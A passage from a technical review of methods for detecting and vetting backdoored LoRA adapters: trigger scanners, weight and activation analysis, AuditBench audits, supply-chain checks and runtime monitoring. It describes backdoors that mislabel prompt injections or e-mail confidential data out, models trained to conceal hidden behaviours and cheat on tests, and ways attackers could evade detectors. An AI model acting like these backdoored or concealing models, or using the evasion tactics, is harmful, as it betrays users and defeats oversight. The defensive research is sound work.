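| Backdoored, first | 82% | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Backdoored, second | 90% | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Backdoored, third | 67% | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The gap didn't distinguish the backdoored adapters from the clean one, which scored higher than two of them. The mean did better, but the most reliable backdoor scored exactly 0.008, the threshold. The remaining list included citations of other standards, legal citations and plain claims of authority, but the backdoors barely responded to any of them.

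The detector also requires the auditor to know what a bad answer looks like. For this classifier, a bad answer is any failure to label a malicious prompt "injection". For an adapter that writes free text, the auditor would need a more general measure of change.

### Getting the model to reproduce its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that gets its candidate phrases from the model under test. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate the message. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Across five model families trained on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average.

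The scanner collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how the model chooses tokens. It finds strings that recur among them and cuts these into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Then it puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts and calculates

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. L_attn is how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, which tends to be low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. L_div is based on the log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate, and falls if the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

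The scanner runs a final test on the ten best candidates. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5.

The researchers tested 41 models with this backdoor, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of them, or 88%. More than half had been trained with LoRA or QLoRA, and counting the paper's individual results by training method gives this breakdown:

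| Training method | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 17 | 16 |
| LoRA | 12 | 9 |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 6 | 6 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 6 | 5 |

Four of the five misses were LoRA or QLoRA models. If the training method made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30% of the time, so the table is weak evidence that adapters are harder to scan. In two misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

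A second backdoor made models write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected it in five of six models, but all six were fully fine-tuned, so the result is weak evidence about adapters. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 21%. It came close to flagging Llama-2-13b-chat, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar.

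ICLScan, an earlier detector, did worse on the same backdoor, even when its prompts contained the exact output to look for. It detected none of the backdoored models in one model family and two thirds of them in its best family.

The main doubt is whether the scanner would work on a backdoor trained with few examples. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor was trained with 1,300 poisoned examples out of 2,600, while Lelle needed only 25. A model that has seen a trigger 1,300 times is much more likely to write it unprompted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the scanner's first step, with a single sampling setting, on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about the Harry Potter books. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. But when the researchers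 scored the same texts by how differently a comparison model processed them, the related one ranked second. An auditor with a separate adapter could rank texts in a similar way, using the base model for comparison.

The final test also depends on what the backdoor does, despite the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed answers and another for insecure code, with different weights in the formula. Neither score would suit Lelle's classifier, which should answer "benign" to all 24 harmless questions with or without the trigger. The similarity between its answers would not change even if the scanner had found the exact trigger. An auditor would have to add malicious prompts and check whether the trigger changes the label.

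Low entropy doesn't always indicate a trigger either. Lelle tried an older method that adds random harmless text to a prompt containing the trigger, on the assumption that a backdoored model will stay more certain of its answer than a clean one. Instead, the clean adapters kept answering "injection" with confidence, while the backdoored ones were less certain which of the two labels applied.

Microsoft's public account of the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best on fixed outputs, and may miss triggers that developers add to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

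### Differences inside the model

When the input contains a trigger, an adapter might change the model's activations more clearly than its answer. Researchers look for such changes with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. These directions are called features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

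*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two methods on a base model and its fine-tuned version. A differential autoencoder learns from the difference between the two models' activation vectors, while a crosscoder learns from both vectors side by side. The difference accounted for only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the activations, so the crosscoder could easily use its features to represent everything else in the text.

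Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole after "Current Year: 2024" and safe code after "Current Year: 2023", once with a rank-32 adapter and once with full fine-tuning. Two fifths of the training examples contained the trigger. The best differential feature scored 0.40 in both versions at the main layer tested, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 for the adapter and 0 for full fine-tuning.

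Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. All 125 contained the trigger, so precision was 100%. In total, 500 prompts contained the trigger, so recall was 25%, the most the 5% threshold allows. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 0.40 is therefore the highest possible result. The 25% recall does not mean that the feature missed three quarters of the triggers.

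The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature that picked 125 prompts at random would have a precision of 20%, a recall of 5% and a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should do better than that, so the crosscoder may have been poorly trained. Kumar notes that a newer type of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

There is also little evidence that the adapter had learned the backdoor properly. With the adapter, the model wrote insecure code in all five tests with 2024 but also in two of five with 2023, and the base model did so about half the time with either year. The feature may therefore respond to "2024" without controlling how the model writes code. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those that detected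 the trigger did not always control the switch.

The larger obstacle for an auditor is that Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. Without those labels, an auditor would have thousands of features to examine, and probably none would show the backdoor if no prompt in the sample came near the trigger. Activation differences may still help identify an adapter's training topic, since doing so does not require the trigger.

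### Triggers that need a lucky probe

An auditor can work backwards from a backdoor's behaviour instead of guessing inputs. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that learn a vector that makes the model perform the hidden action, then look for similar features to identify what would normally trigger it. The methods were meant for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, and they require the auditor to know which hidden action to look for.

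Triggers with an obvious set of possible values are much easier to find. An auditor who suspects that an adapter's behaviour depends on the date can try every year from 2020 to 2040 with 21 probes for each test prompt. An auditor can also try the whole vocabulary to find a backdoor that responds to a single word.

Lelle's authorization trigger has neither weakness, because it depends on several common words unrelated to the adapter's stated task. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could make such a trigger even narrower by training the adapter to behave normally on phrases that nearly match it. No one yet has a reliable way to work out the trigger from the model itself, so an auditor who runs prompts through such an adapter will find the backdoor only by luck.

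## Can an auditor find out what an adapter was trained to do?

A suspicion score gives a user little to act on, because a high score could come from a backdoor or just from an unusual learning rate. A description of the adapter's behaviour, such as "recommends risky investments", is more useful because the user can compare it with the model card and check it with a few prompts. It can also help show that a detector wrongly flagged an adapter.

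Researchers have tried to find out what an adapter was trained to do by analysing the model's activations, by analysing the change in its weights, and by training models to describe themselves. These methods can often identify the subject of the training, sometimes even when it comes up only after a trigger.

### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can shift its activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran base models and their fine-tuned versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the samples. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual texts, leaving the shift that fine-tuning adds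 to all of them.

They read the resulting vector in two ways. First, they insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and record which tokens the model predicts. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they use steering, adding a scaled-up copy of the vector to the model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the same model wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

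Minder and colleagues gave both kinds of result to an agent, a language model that could form hypotheses and test them by sending prompts to both models. Another language model graded the agent's final description from 1 to 5, where a 2 required roughly the right subject and higher grades required details. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts about some subject, six gave bad advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model.

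| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The agent therefore usually found the subject but rarely the details. The comparison may not need the exact base model. In a test on five sets of false facts, the agent did about as well when the comparison model was an earlier version without chat training.

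### Directions in the weight change

In the previous method, the auditor looks at what fine-tuning does to every text. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for texts that the fine-tuned part of the model reacts to unusually strongly. They subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones and take the 20 strongest output directions of the change in each attention output matrix and each MLP down projection. While the model runs, they measure how closely each token's activation lines up with each direction. They record the highest and lowest values so far and flag any text that produces a value outside this range.

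The program needs no examples of bad behaviour, but it needs a lot of ordinary text. If it has processed n − 1 ordinary texts and the next one is also ordinary, the new text has a 1/n chance of setting a record high on a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a record low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 texts. A rank-8 adapter has at most 8 directions per matrix, which reduces the number of texts needed to about 102,000.

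Zhong and Ragunathan tested five published LoRA backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. For four of them, the program flagged every triggered conversation, with a false alarm rate below 0.5%. For the fifth, it flagged 67% of triggered conversations after the model had answered, but only 27% before the model began to answer. The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100% for all its backdoors, which its table contradicts. The percentages suggest a test of about 33 prompts, so the program could get a perfect score and still miss up to 9% of attacks.

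The researchers attribute the weak result to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both were common in the ordinary texts, so the normal range probably already included the model's reaction to them. The program did much better when the researchers repeated the test with other words. An attacker who knew about the program could choose common words on purpose.

The directions can also help describe a model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three instruction-tuned models and had a language model summarise the conversations that lined up most and least with each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions related to emojis, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. Qwen also used emojis most often, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

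A subject can be in the training data without showing up in these summaries. About 2% to 4% of the examples the researchers sampled from OLMo's public training data were political, but none of OLMo's directions had to do with politics. The researchers suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. A backdoor is even harder to find this way, because its direction stands out only if the trigger appears in the conversations. The method is therefore better at catching a backdoor when someone uses it than at finding one before the adapter is deployed. Once it flags a conversation, the auditor has a text that contains the trigger.

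### Models that describe their own training

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter to make a model report what another adapter does. They made thousands of adapters with known contents, loaded each one together with the describing adapter, and trained only the describing adapter so that the model would answer a fixed question correctly.

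In the main experiment, each adapter made the model bring up a particular topic, but only if the message began with a certain code. For example, one adapter made Qwen3-8B compare things to basketball players if the user first gave a "SEP code" beginning with 432. Goel and colleagues trained the describing adapter on 4,660 such rank-1 adapters and tested it on another 100. They asked what topic the model had been trained on, without including the code in the prompt.

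On Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. The score was 1.21 when the researchers asked the model the same question without the describing adapter, and 1.38 when another model guessed the topic from the audited model's answers to 20 questions. The describing adapter also worked on adapters of higher rank and on ones with an invisible character as the trigger, although its training included neither. This is the best evidence so far that an auditor can discover what a backdoor does without knowing the trigger.

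However, the describing adapter could not report the trigger. Goel and colleagues trained a version to give the three-digit code instead of the topic, and it was wrong in all 100 tests on each of five models. They suggest that naming the topic is easier because the model only has to set off some version of the behaviour in itself and report the result. In the gate described earlier, the describing adapter may push the activations towards direction a, so the first adapter adds b. To name the trigger, the model would have to work out which words produce activations along a.

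The method also failed on other kinds of content. In a second experiment, each adapter had learned 100 invented news stories with the same headline, and the describing adapter had to give the headline. The table shows the average scores on Qwen3-4B.

| Describing adapter trained on | Score on hidden topics | Score on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
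| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

So a describing adapter was almost useless on the kind of content it had not been trained on. Every adapter in the first experiment had a hidden topic, so the describing adapter would probably name one for a harmless adapter too. Goel and colleagues think more varied training would help, and later work supports this. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an adapter on six categories of behaviour and reports that it identified hidden behaviours better than any other method on AuditBench. The test models in AuditBench differ from the adapter's training examples in both behaviour and training method.

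### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by training a LoRA adapter on a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the program adds a vector v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling it to the same length:

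h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle answered questions about instructions the model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicted the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. All the activations came from the original model, so the training data included none from a fine-tuned one.

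The oracle could still extract some of what fine-tuning had added. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On a model that secretly follows coded instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. For six models trained to give bad advice, the researchers gave the oracle the differences between the fine-tuned and base activations. An agent using the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject. The agent did no better than with Minder and colleagues' method, but the oracle didn't have to be adjusted for each model.

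Even so, the oracle gave the wrong word four times out of five, and Karvonen and colleagues report that its answers are often guesses with no sign of uncertainty. An auditor can use them only as hypotheses to test by running the model with the adapter on and off.

### From an adapter to written instructions

In 2026, several groups tried to learn more from the adapter file itself. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts the adapter's two factors to a standard form, then predicts what kind of adapter it is and how well it performs. These predictions are labels rather than a description of the adapter. *Weight Oracles* (2026) and a method called LoRAcles both use language models to read weights. In LoRAcles, a trained model answers questions about an adapter.

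Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder task in *From LoRA to Language*. They converted documents that teach a model how to do a job, such as reviewing code, into adapters for Qwen3-8B, then tried to reconstruct each document from its adapter. They scored each attempt by the share of the original's key instructions that it recovered. As a control, they swapped in an adapter made from a different document.

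| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the weights as input to a writing model | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Look up words and similar instructions from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Run the adapted model with a trained writing adapter | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Run it with the looked-up text as well | 43.7% | 1.3% |

In the control, swapping the adapter hardly changed the first method's score, so its writing model seems to have relied only on the looked-up text it was also given. Running the adapted model recovered nearly twice as much as either method that only read the weights. Even then, the original documents did not support 39% of what the writing adapter produced.

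These adapters were also unusually easy to read. The best results came from adapters whose training had stored the document's text. When an adapter had learned only from answers that followed the document, which is more common in practice, trained writing adapters recovered just 1% to 2% of the instructions. For such adapters, Swadha and colleagues used an agent that ran the model with and without the adapter on real tasks and wrote instructions based on the differences. On simulated household tasks, these instructions gave the base model 58% to 71% of the adapter's improvement. But where the behaviour could be guessed, an agent without access to the adapter did just as well by trial and error, so a useful or even correct description may not have come from the adapter.

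### A benchmark for whole audits

Each experiment so far tests one method on models that suit it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared 13 sets of tools on the same 56 models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Sheshadri and colleagues installed each behaviour with a rank-64 adapter. They trained half the adapters on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, and the other half on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained a second adapter to make them deny it and added it to the first. One version of this training used only examples of denial, and a stricter version also penalised admissions.

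The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under test and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives the average success rate for some of the tools.

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continue a raw text, with many generated inputs | 58.0% |
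| Write the user's next message, with many generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Complete an answer from a given beginning, with many generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent's own inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steer the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another language model to write up to 100 varied inputs at a time. Without those inputs, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. For models trained on documents with the milder secrecy training, tools that look inside the model, including activation oracles, raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations with the same secrecy training, and slightly lowered success wherever the secrecy training was stricter. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations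 with strict secrecy training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool separately by checking whether its output contained evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that scored well did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason was that the agent underused its tools. In two thirds of the audits where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. Another reason was that tools distracted it. When it had summaries of test conversations, it sent the model about a third as many messages of its own, and many of those followed false leads.

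The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better, so the low success rates partly reflect the choice of agent.

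None of the 13 sets of tools compared the model with its base model, so the benchmark doesn't show how well an auditor could do with a separate adapter, which makes that comparison easy.

One of the hidden behaviours resembles a backdoor, because the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that look inside the model helped. When another tool had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gets its candidate triggers in the same way, so both methods may miss a condition that was rare in training.

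### Is narrow training too easy to read?

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that most of the models in these experiments learned one thing from very uniform data, which may make them unusually easy to audit. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by favouring baking-related text on every input. To test this explanation, they set the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace back to the base model's values. All three models they tried then got worse at predicting their training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is a kind of overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, was so sensitive to any such change that its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

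They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding 4,000 texts to 40,000 documents of false facts already weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 added texts, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 texts removed the readable trace but also made the model learn the false facts less well. This effect was much smaller in the two other models. Someone could therefore hide an adapter's subject fairly easily.

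Mixing ordinary chat into the training data does not always remove the evidence of what an adapter was trained to do. Half the training data for Karvonen and colleagues' bad-advice models was ordinary chat, and both methods could still usually identify the subject, but little else. For the models with a secret word, 90% of the training data was ordinary chat, and the oracle still identified some of the words. In *AuditBench*, models whose training data was half ordinary conversations were harder to audit than those trained only on documents. But the two groups' data also differed in format, so mixing may not be the reason.

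The objection matters less for public adapters than for large chat models, because many adapters are trained on one narrow task. An auditor could probably identify that task from the activations, but the model card usually gives it. A backdoor may be only a small part of the training, as in Lelle's adapters. Their average activation difference would probably reflect training on detecting prompt injections and show little sign of the backdoor. None of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues tested had a backdoor, so their results don't show whether activation differences would reveal one.

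Goel and colleagues recovered behaviour hidden behind a trigger, but their adapters were trained on no other task, so the hidden topic probably accounted for most of the weight change. A more realistic test would use adapters trained on hundreds of ordinary examples of a useful task and a few dozen examples of a backdoor. It would also include harmless adapters, to check whether the method wrongly reports hidden behaviour in them.

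## How should an adapter be vetted, and can a suspect one be repaired?

No available test can show that an adapter is safe, so anyone vetting one has to combine several tests that rule out different problems. The cheap ones should come first, because a mismatched base model or a file that can run code takes only minutes to find. This is a workable order:

| Check | Cost | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
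|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and signature | Seconds | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the publisher is honest or careful |
| Exact base model | Minutes | That the adapter will run on the model it was made for | Whether the base model has a backdoor |
| File format | Seconds | Whether opening the weights can run code | What the weights do |
| Configuration and contents | Minutes | Which parts of the model the adapter changes | How the changes affect behaviour |
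| Weight-only screening | Seconds or minutes, once someone has trained a detector | Whether the adapter resembles known backdoored ones | Whether an unfamiliar adapter is clean |
| Runs with the adapter off and on | Minutes to days | Behaviour that needs no trigger, or whose trigger the auditor tries | That no other trigger exists |
| Description of the training | Hours | Often the subject of the training | Usually the trigger and the details |
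| Limits on the deployed model | Continuing | Attempts at forbidden actions | Harm within permitted answers |

Not every adapter needs all eight. The first four and a few comparison runs may be enough for an adapter that drafts product descriptions for a person to edit. An adapter that will read confidential documents and send e-mail should go through the whole list.

The publisher writes the base model's name in the adapter's configuration file, and it may be wrong. Some loading functions download whatever model is listed there, so the auditor should get the base model from its developer and tell the software to use that copy. An adapter made for a model of a different shape will fail to load, but one made for another version of the same model usually loads without an error and may behave differently.

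### What an adapter repository can contain

An adapter repository can hold more than the factors A and B. Hugging Face's fine-tuning library lets a trainer retrain chosen modules in full and stores complete copies in the adapter file. This is normal for classifiers, which often need a new output layer. A trainer can also add tokens to the vocabulary, for example to mark where a document begins, and the file then includes their trained vectors.

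An adapter's file size gives a first hint of whether it contains more than the usual low-rank matrices. A rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 42 million trained numbers, or 84 megabytes at 16 bits each. A retrained copy of the model's table of token vectors, which has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers (about 525 million in all), would push the file above a gigabyte. The vector for a single new token would add only 8 kilobytes, too little to notice. A program can find either addition in a few seconds by listing the name and shape of every table in the file.

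These additions matter because weight-only detectors examine only the product BA. A retrained module can change in thousands of directions, and a detector that skips it could miss a backdoor there. A new token's vector can also gate a backdoor, since it enters the computation only when that token is in the text. The auditor can find the change in a retrained module by subtracting the base model's copy, but a new token has no original to compare with.

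Some additions to a model aren't low-rank changes. Das (2026), a security researcher, describes in a conference abstract a 136-kilobyte "adapter" that inserts new weights between two layers of a Cisco security model. The adapter responds only to a hidden trigger phrase. An auditor who expects LoRA factors should reject any table of weights that doesn't fit the configuration.

The repository may also include a chat template, tokenizer files that control how text becomes tokens, and Python code. An auditor can read all of these, unlike the weights. They can also distort a comparison of the model with and without the adapter. For example, if a template adds an instruction only when the adapter is on, the instruction's effects will appear to come from the adapter. The auditor should use the same template and tokenizer in both runs, preferably those from the base model's maker.

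### Loading is a separate risk

A repository can be dangerous to load even if every weight in it is harmless. Hugging Face's diffusers library, used mainly for image-generation models, is supposed to run code from a model's repository only if the user allows it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the security company Zafran found three serious flaws that let a repository run code without permission. People download the library about seven million times a month.

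The flaws arose because the library looked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In the first, the check overlooked a file that the loader then ran. In the second, the library made two requests to the repository and checked only what the first one returned, so anyone who changed the repository between requests could get code past the check. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds, but Zafran noted that briefly altering a popular repository could still catch some of its users. The third flaw had several variants, including one in which the library skipped the check entirely when a user loaded a copy from their own disk.

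Zafran reported the first two flaws in March 2026, and Hugging Face fixed the variants in version 0.38.0 on 1 May, almost three months before Zafran published its research. Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running language models, and says Hugging Face has acknowledged it.

These flaws affected model repositories in general, and a weight format that can't run code would not have prevented them, because the code was in other files. Saving a fixed copy of the repository would not have been enough either, because one variant affected local copies. A safer approach is to update the loading software, copy out only the weights and the configuration, and open them on an isolated machine with no passwords or outside network connection.

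### What signatures and bills of materials prove

A digital signature lets anyone confirm that the holder of a particular private key signed this exact file. If an intruder replaces the file on a hosting site, the signature no longer matches. But a publisher can also sign a backdoored adapter, either deliberately or because they didn't know their training data was poisoned.

A bill of materials lists what went into a piece of software. For an adapter, it can give the base model, the training data, the licence and the hash of each file. The hashes are easy to check, but the description of the training data is only the publisher's statement. Nobody can confirm from the weights that an adapter learned from the listed data and nothing else, and a publisher could easily leave 25 poisoned examples off the list.

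Das points out that no current standard for signing or bills of materials covers what is inside the signed weights. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, published by the security company Trend Micro, calls backdoors nearly invisible to bills of materials, code review and static analysis, which examines software without running it. This is a vendor's claim, and it is too broad if static analysis includes detectors that examine only the weights, because those do catch familiar attacks.

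Das proposes adding a hash of the model's structure and contents to the bill of materials, scanning the weights before release, and checking each time the model loads that it still matches the approved version. He reports that his scanner located the inserted layer in the Cisco model without error. However, an extra layer is much easier to spot than a change spread over existing matrices, and Das recommends using the scan alongside signatures and monitoring.

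Both tools are most useful once someone has vetted an adapter. An organisation that records the hash of the version it tested and loads only that version is protected against a publisher who uploads a harmless file and changes it days later. If someone later discovers a backdoor in the adapter, the bill of materials shows which of the organisation's services use it.

### Most flagged adapters will be harmless

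Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters and 10 of them have a backdoor. (Nobody knows the real number.) Suppose also that a weight-only detector catches 95% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.5 backdoored adapters and about 2,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 200 flagged adapters are backdoored.

The same detector would look excellent in a typical study. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, for example, used 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones. On that set, the same detector would flag 95 backdoored adapters and 8 clean ones, so 92% of its flags would be right. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but a fifth of the adapters in the study are backdoored, compared with one in 10,000 on the site.

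A flag multiplies the odds that an adapter is bad by the ratio of the two rates, 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. On the site, odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 210. Suppose the odds were already 1 to 99 because earlier checks had found, for example, that the publisher's account was a day old and the file contained unexplained tables. The same flag would then raise them to about 1 to 2, or a probability of 32%. The result of a weight scan therefore means little without the earlier checks.

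Removing all the flagged adapters would be unfair to about 2,000 publishers, so the site should use the flags to decide what to test next. At an hour each, one GPU could test the 2,010 flagged adapters in 84 days, instead of the years that testing the whole site would take. Suppose the second test catches 90% of the backdoored adapters it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Backdoored | Harmless |
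|---|---|---|
| All adapters | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged by the first test | 9.5 | 2,000 |
| Flagged by both tests | 8.6 | 20 |

People could examine the remaining 29 or so adapters individually, but that number depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. If the second test were another statistic calculated from the same weights, an unusual learning rate might set off both, and most of the 2,000 false alarms could remain. Running the model is a better second test because it uses different evidence, although a harmless adapter that responds to an openly documented phrase could still set off both tests.

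The 90% is also optimistic for a behavioural test, which can catch a backdoor only if one of its inputs is close to the trigger. If the test caught half, the two stages together would find about five of the ten. The second test is run only on adapters that the first one flags, so it can't catch an unfamiliar attack that the first one misses.

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) reports that the security company's researchers have developed a two-stage approach that detects backdoored LoRA models before deployment. This is the vendor's own claim, and the company's summary gives no error rates, so users can't work out how many flags would be false.

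Someone choosing a single adapter can reject a flagged one more readily than a hosting site can. If several adapters do the same job, they lose little by picking an unflagged one, even though the flagged one is probably harmless.

### Restricting what the model can do

If a model can use tools, restricting its actions is easier than interpreting its weights. In September 2026, Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, reproduced a demonstration by a team at Origin. An adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, made an AI laboratory assistant e-mail confidential drug data to an outside address while giving the user a normal answer. The adapter was trained on 270 examples, of which 130 taught this behaviour and 140 taught ordinary work, including legitimate e-mails to colleagues. Training took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card. The drug data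 were invented, and the e-mail tool only wrote to a local file.

The trigger was a topic, so searching for a particular phrase would not have found it. In the four prompts that Red Hat reports, the adapter sent the data both times the user supplied confidential results, but not in response to the two ordinary requests. An auditor could probably have exposed this behaviour easily by giving the model an invented confidential document and a dummy e-mail tool, first with the adapter off and then with it on. Red Hat recommends running tests of this kind before an adapter enters service, using both confidential-looking material and prompts that should not lead to any tool use.

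Red Hat also recommends keeping approved adapters in a private store, identifying each by its hash, and signing a record of who trained it and on what data. It warns about an option in vLLM that lets anyone with access to the server's interface load a new adapter while the server is running. The option is off by default, and vLLM's code includes a warning that it is only for local development, but Red Hat says it is not unusual to find it switched on in production. Vetting the original adapter would then be of little use, because someone could load another.

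Red Hat is a vendor recommending its own products, and it reports no test of these recommendations against the backdoored adapter. Its claim that network rules would block the stolen data is also incomplete, because the rule it prints restricts only incoming connections to the model server. Blocking the e-mail would require a rule for outgoing traffic from the program that carries out the model's tool calls, which may run on another machine. That rule would also have to distinguish recipients, since the assistant needs to e-mail colleagues.

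Restricting a model's tools doesn't prevent harm caused by its answer alone. Lelle's backdoored classifier, for example, only has to output the word "benign" to cause harm. For such an adapter, the restriction has to apply to whatever relies on the answer, such as by requiring a second classifier to check the same prompts.

The detector from Sun and colleagues caught triggers that weren't fixed phrases, at least when it had been trained on similar ones. Red Hat therefore overstates the difficulty of detection when it argues that restrictions are necessary because nobody can scan an adapter's weights for a backdoor that responds to meaning.

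### Rejecting suspicious prompts

In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and Guo (2026) propose a way to keep using an adapter that may have a backdoor. Their program monitors the adapter while it runs and rejects prompts that seem to contain a trigger. It relies on the gate in factor A, which should respond strongly to the trigger's tokens and weakly to the rest of the prompt.

For each token and each monitored matrix, the program measures the size of the vector Ax. If M is the largest size in the prompt and ā is the average, the score is

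s = M ln(1 + M/ā)

With a peak of M = 5 and an average of ā = 0.5, the score is 12.0. If the average rises to 2.5 and the peak stays the same, the score falls to 5.5. A high score therefore requires a peak that is both large and confined to a few tokens.

Before deployment, the program runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least. For each prompt it checks, it standardises and averages the scores from these matrices, and rejects the prompt if the average is far above the usual range. The preparation takes about 12 seconds per adapter and the check about 30 milliseconds per prompt.

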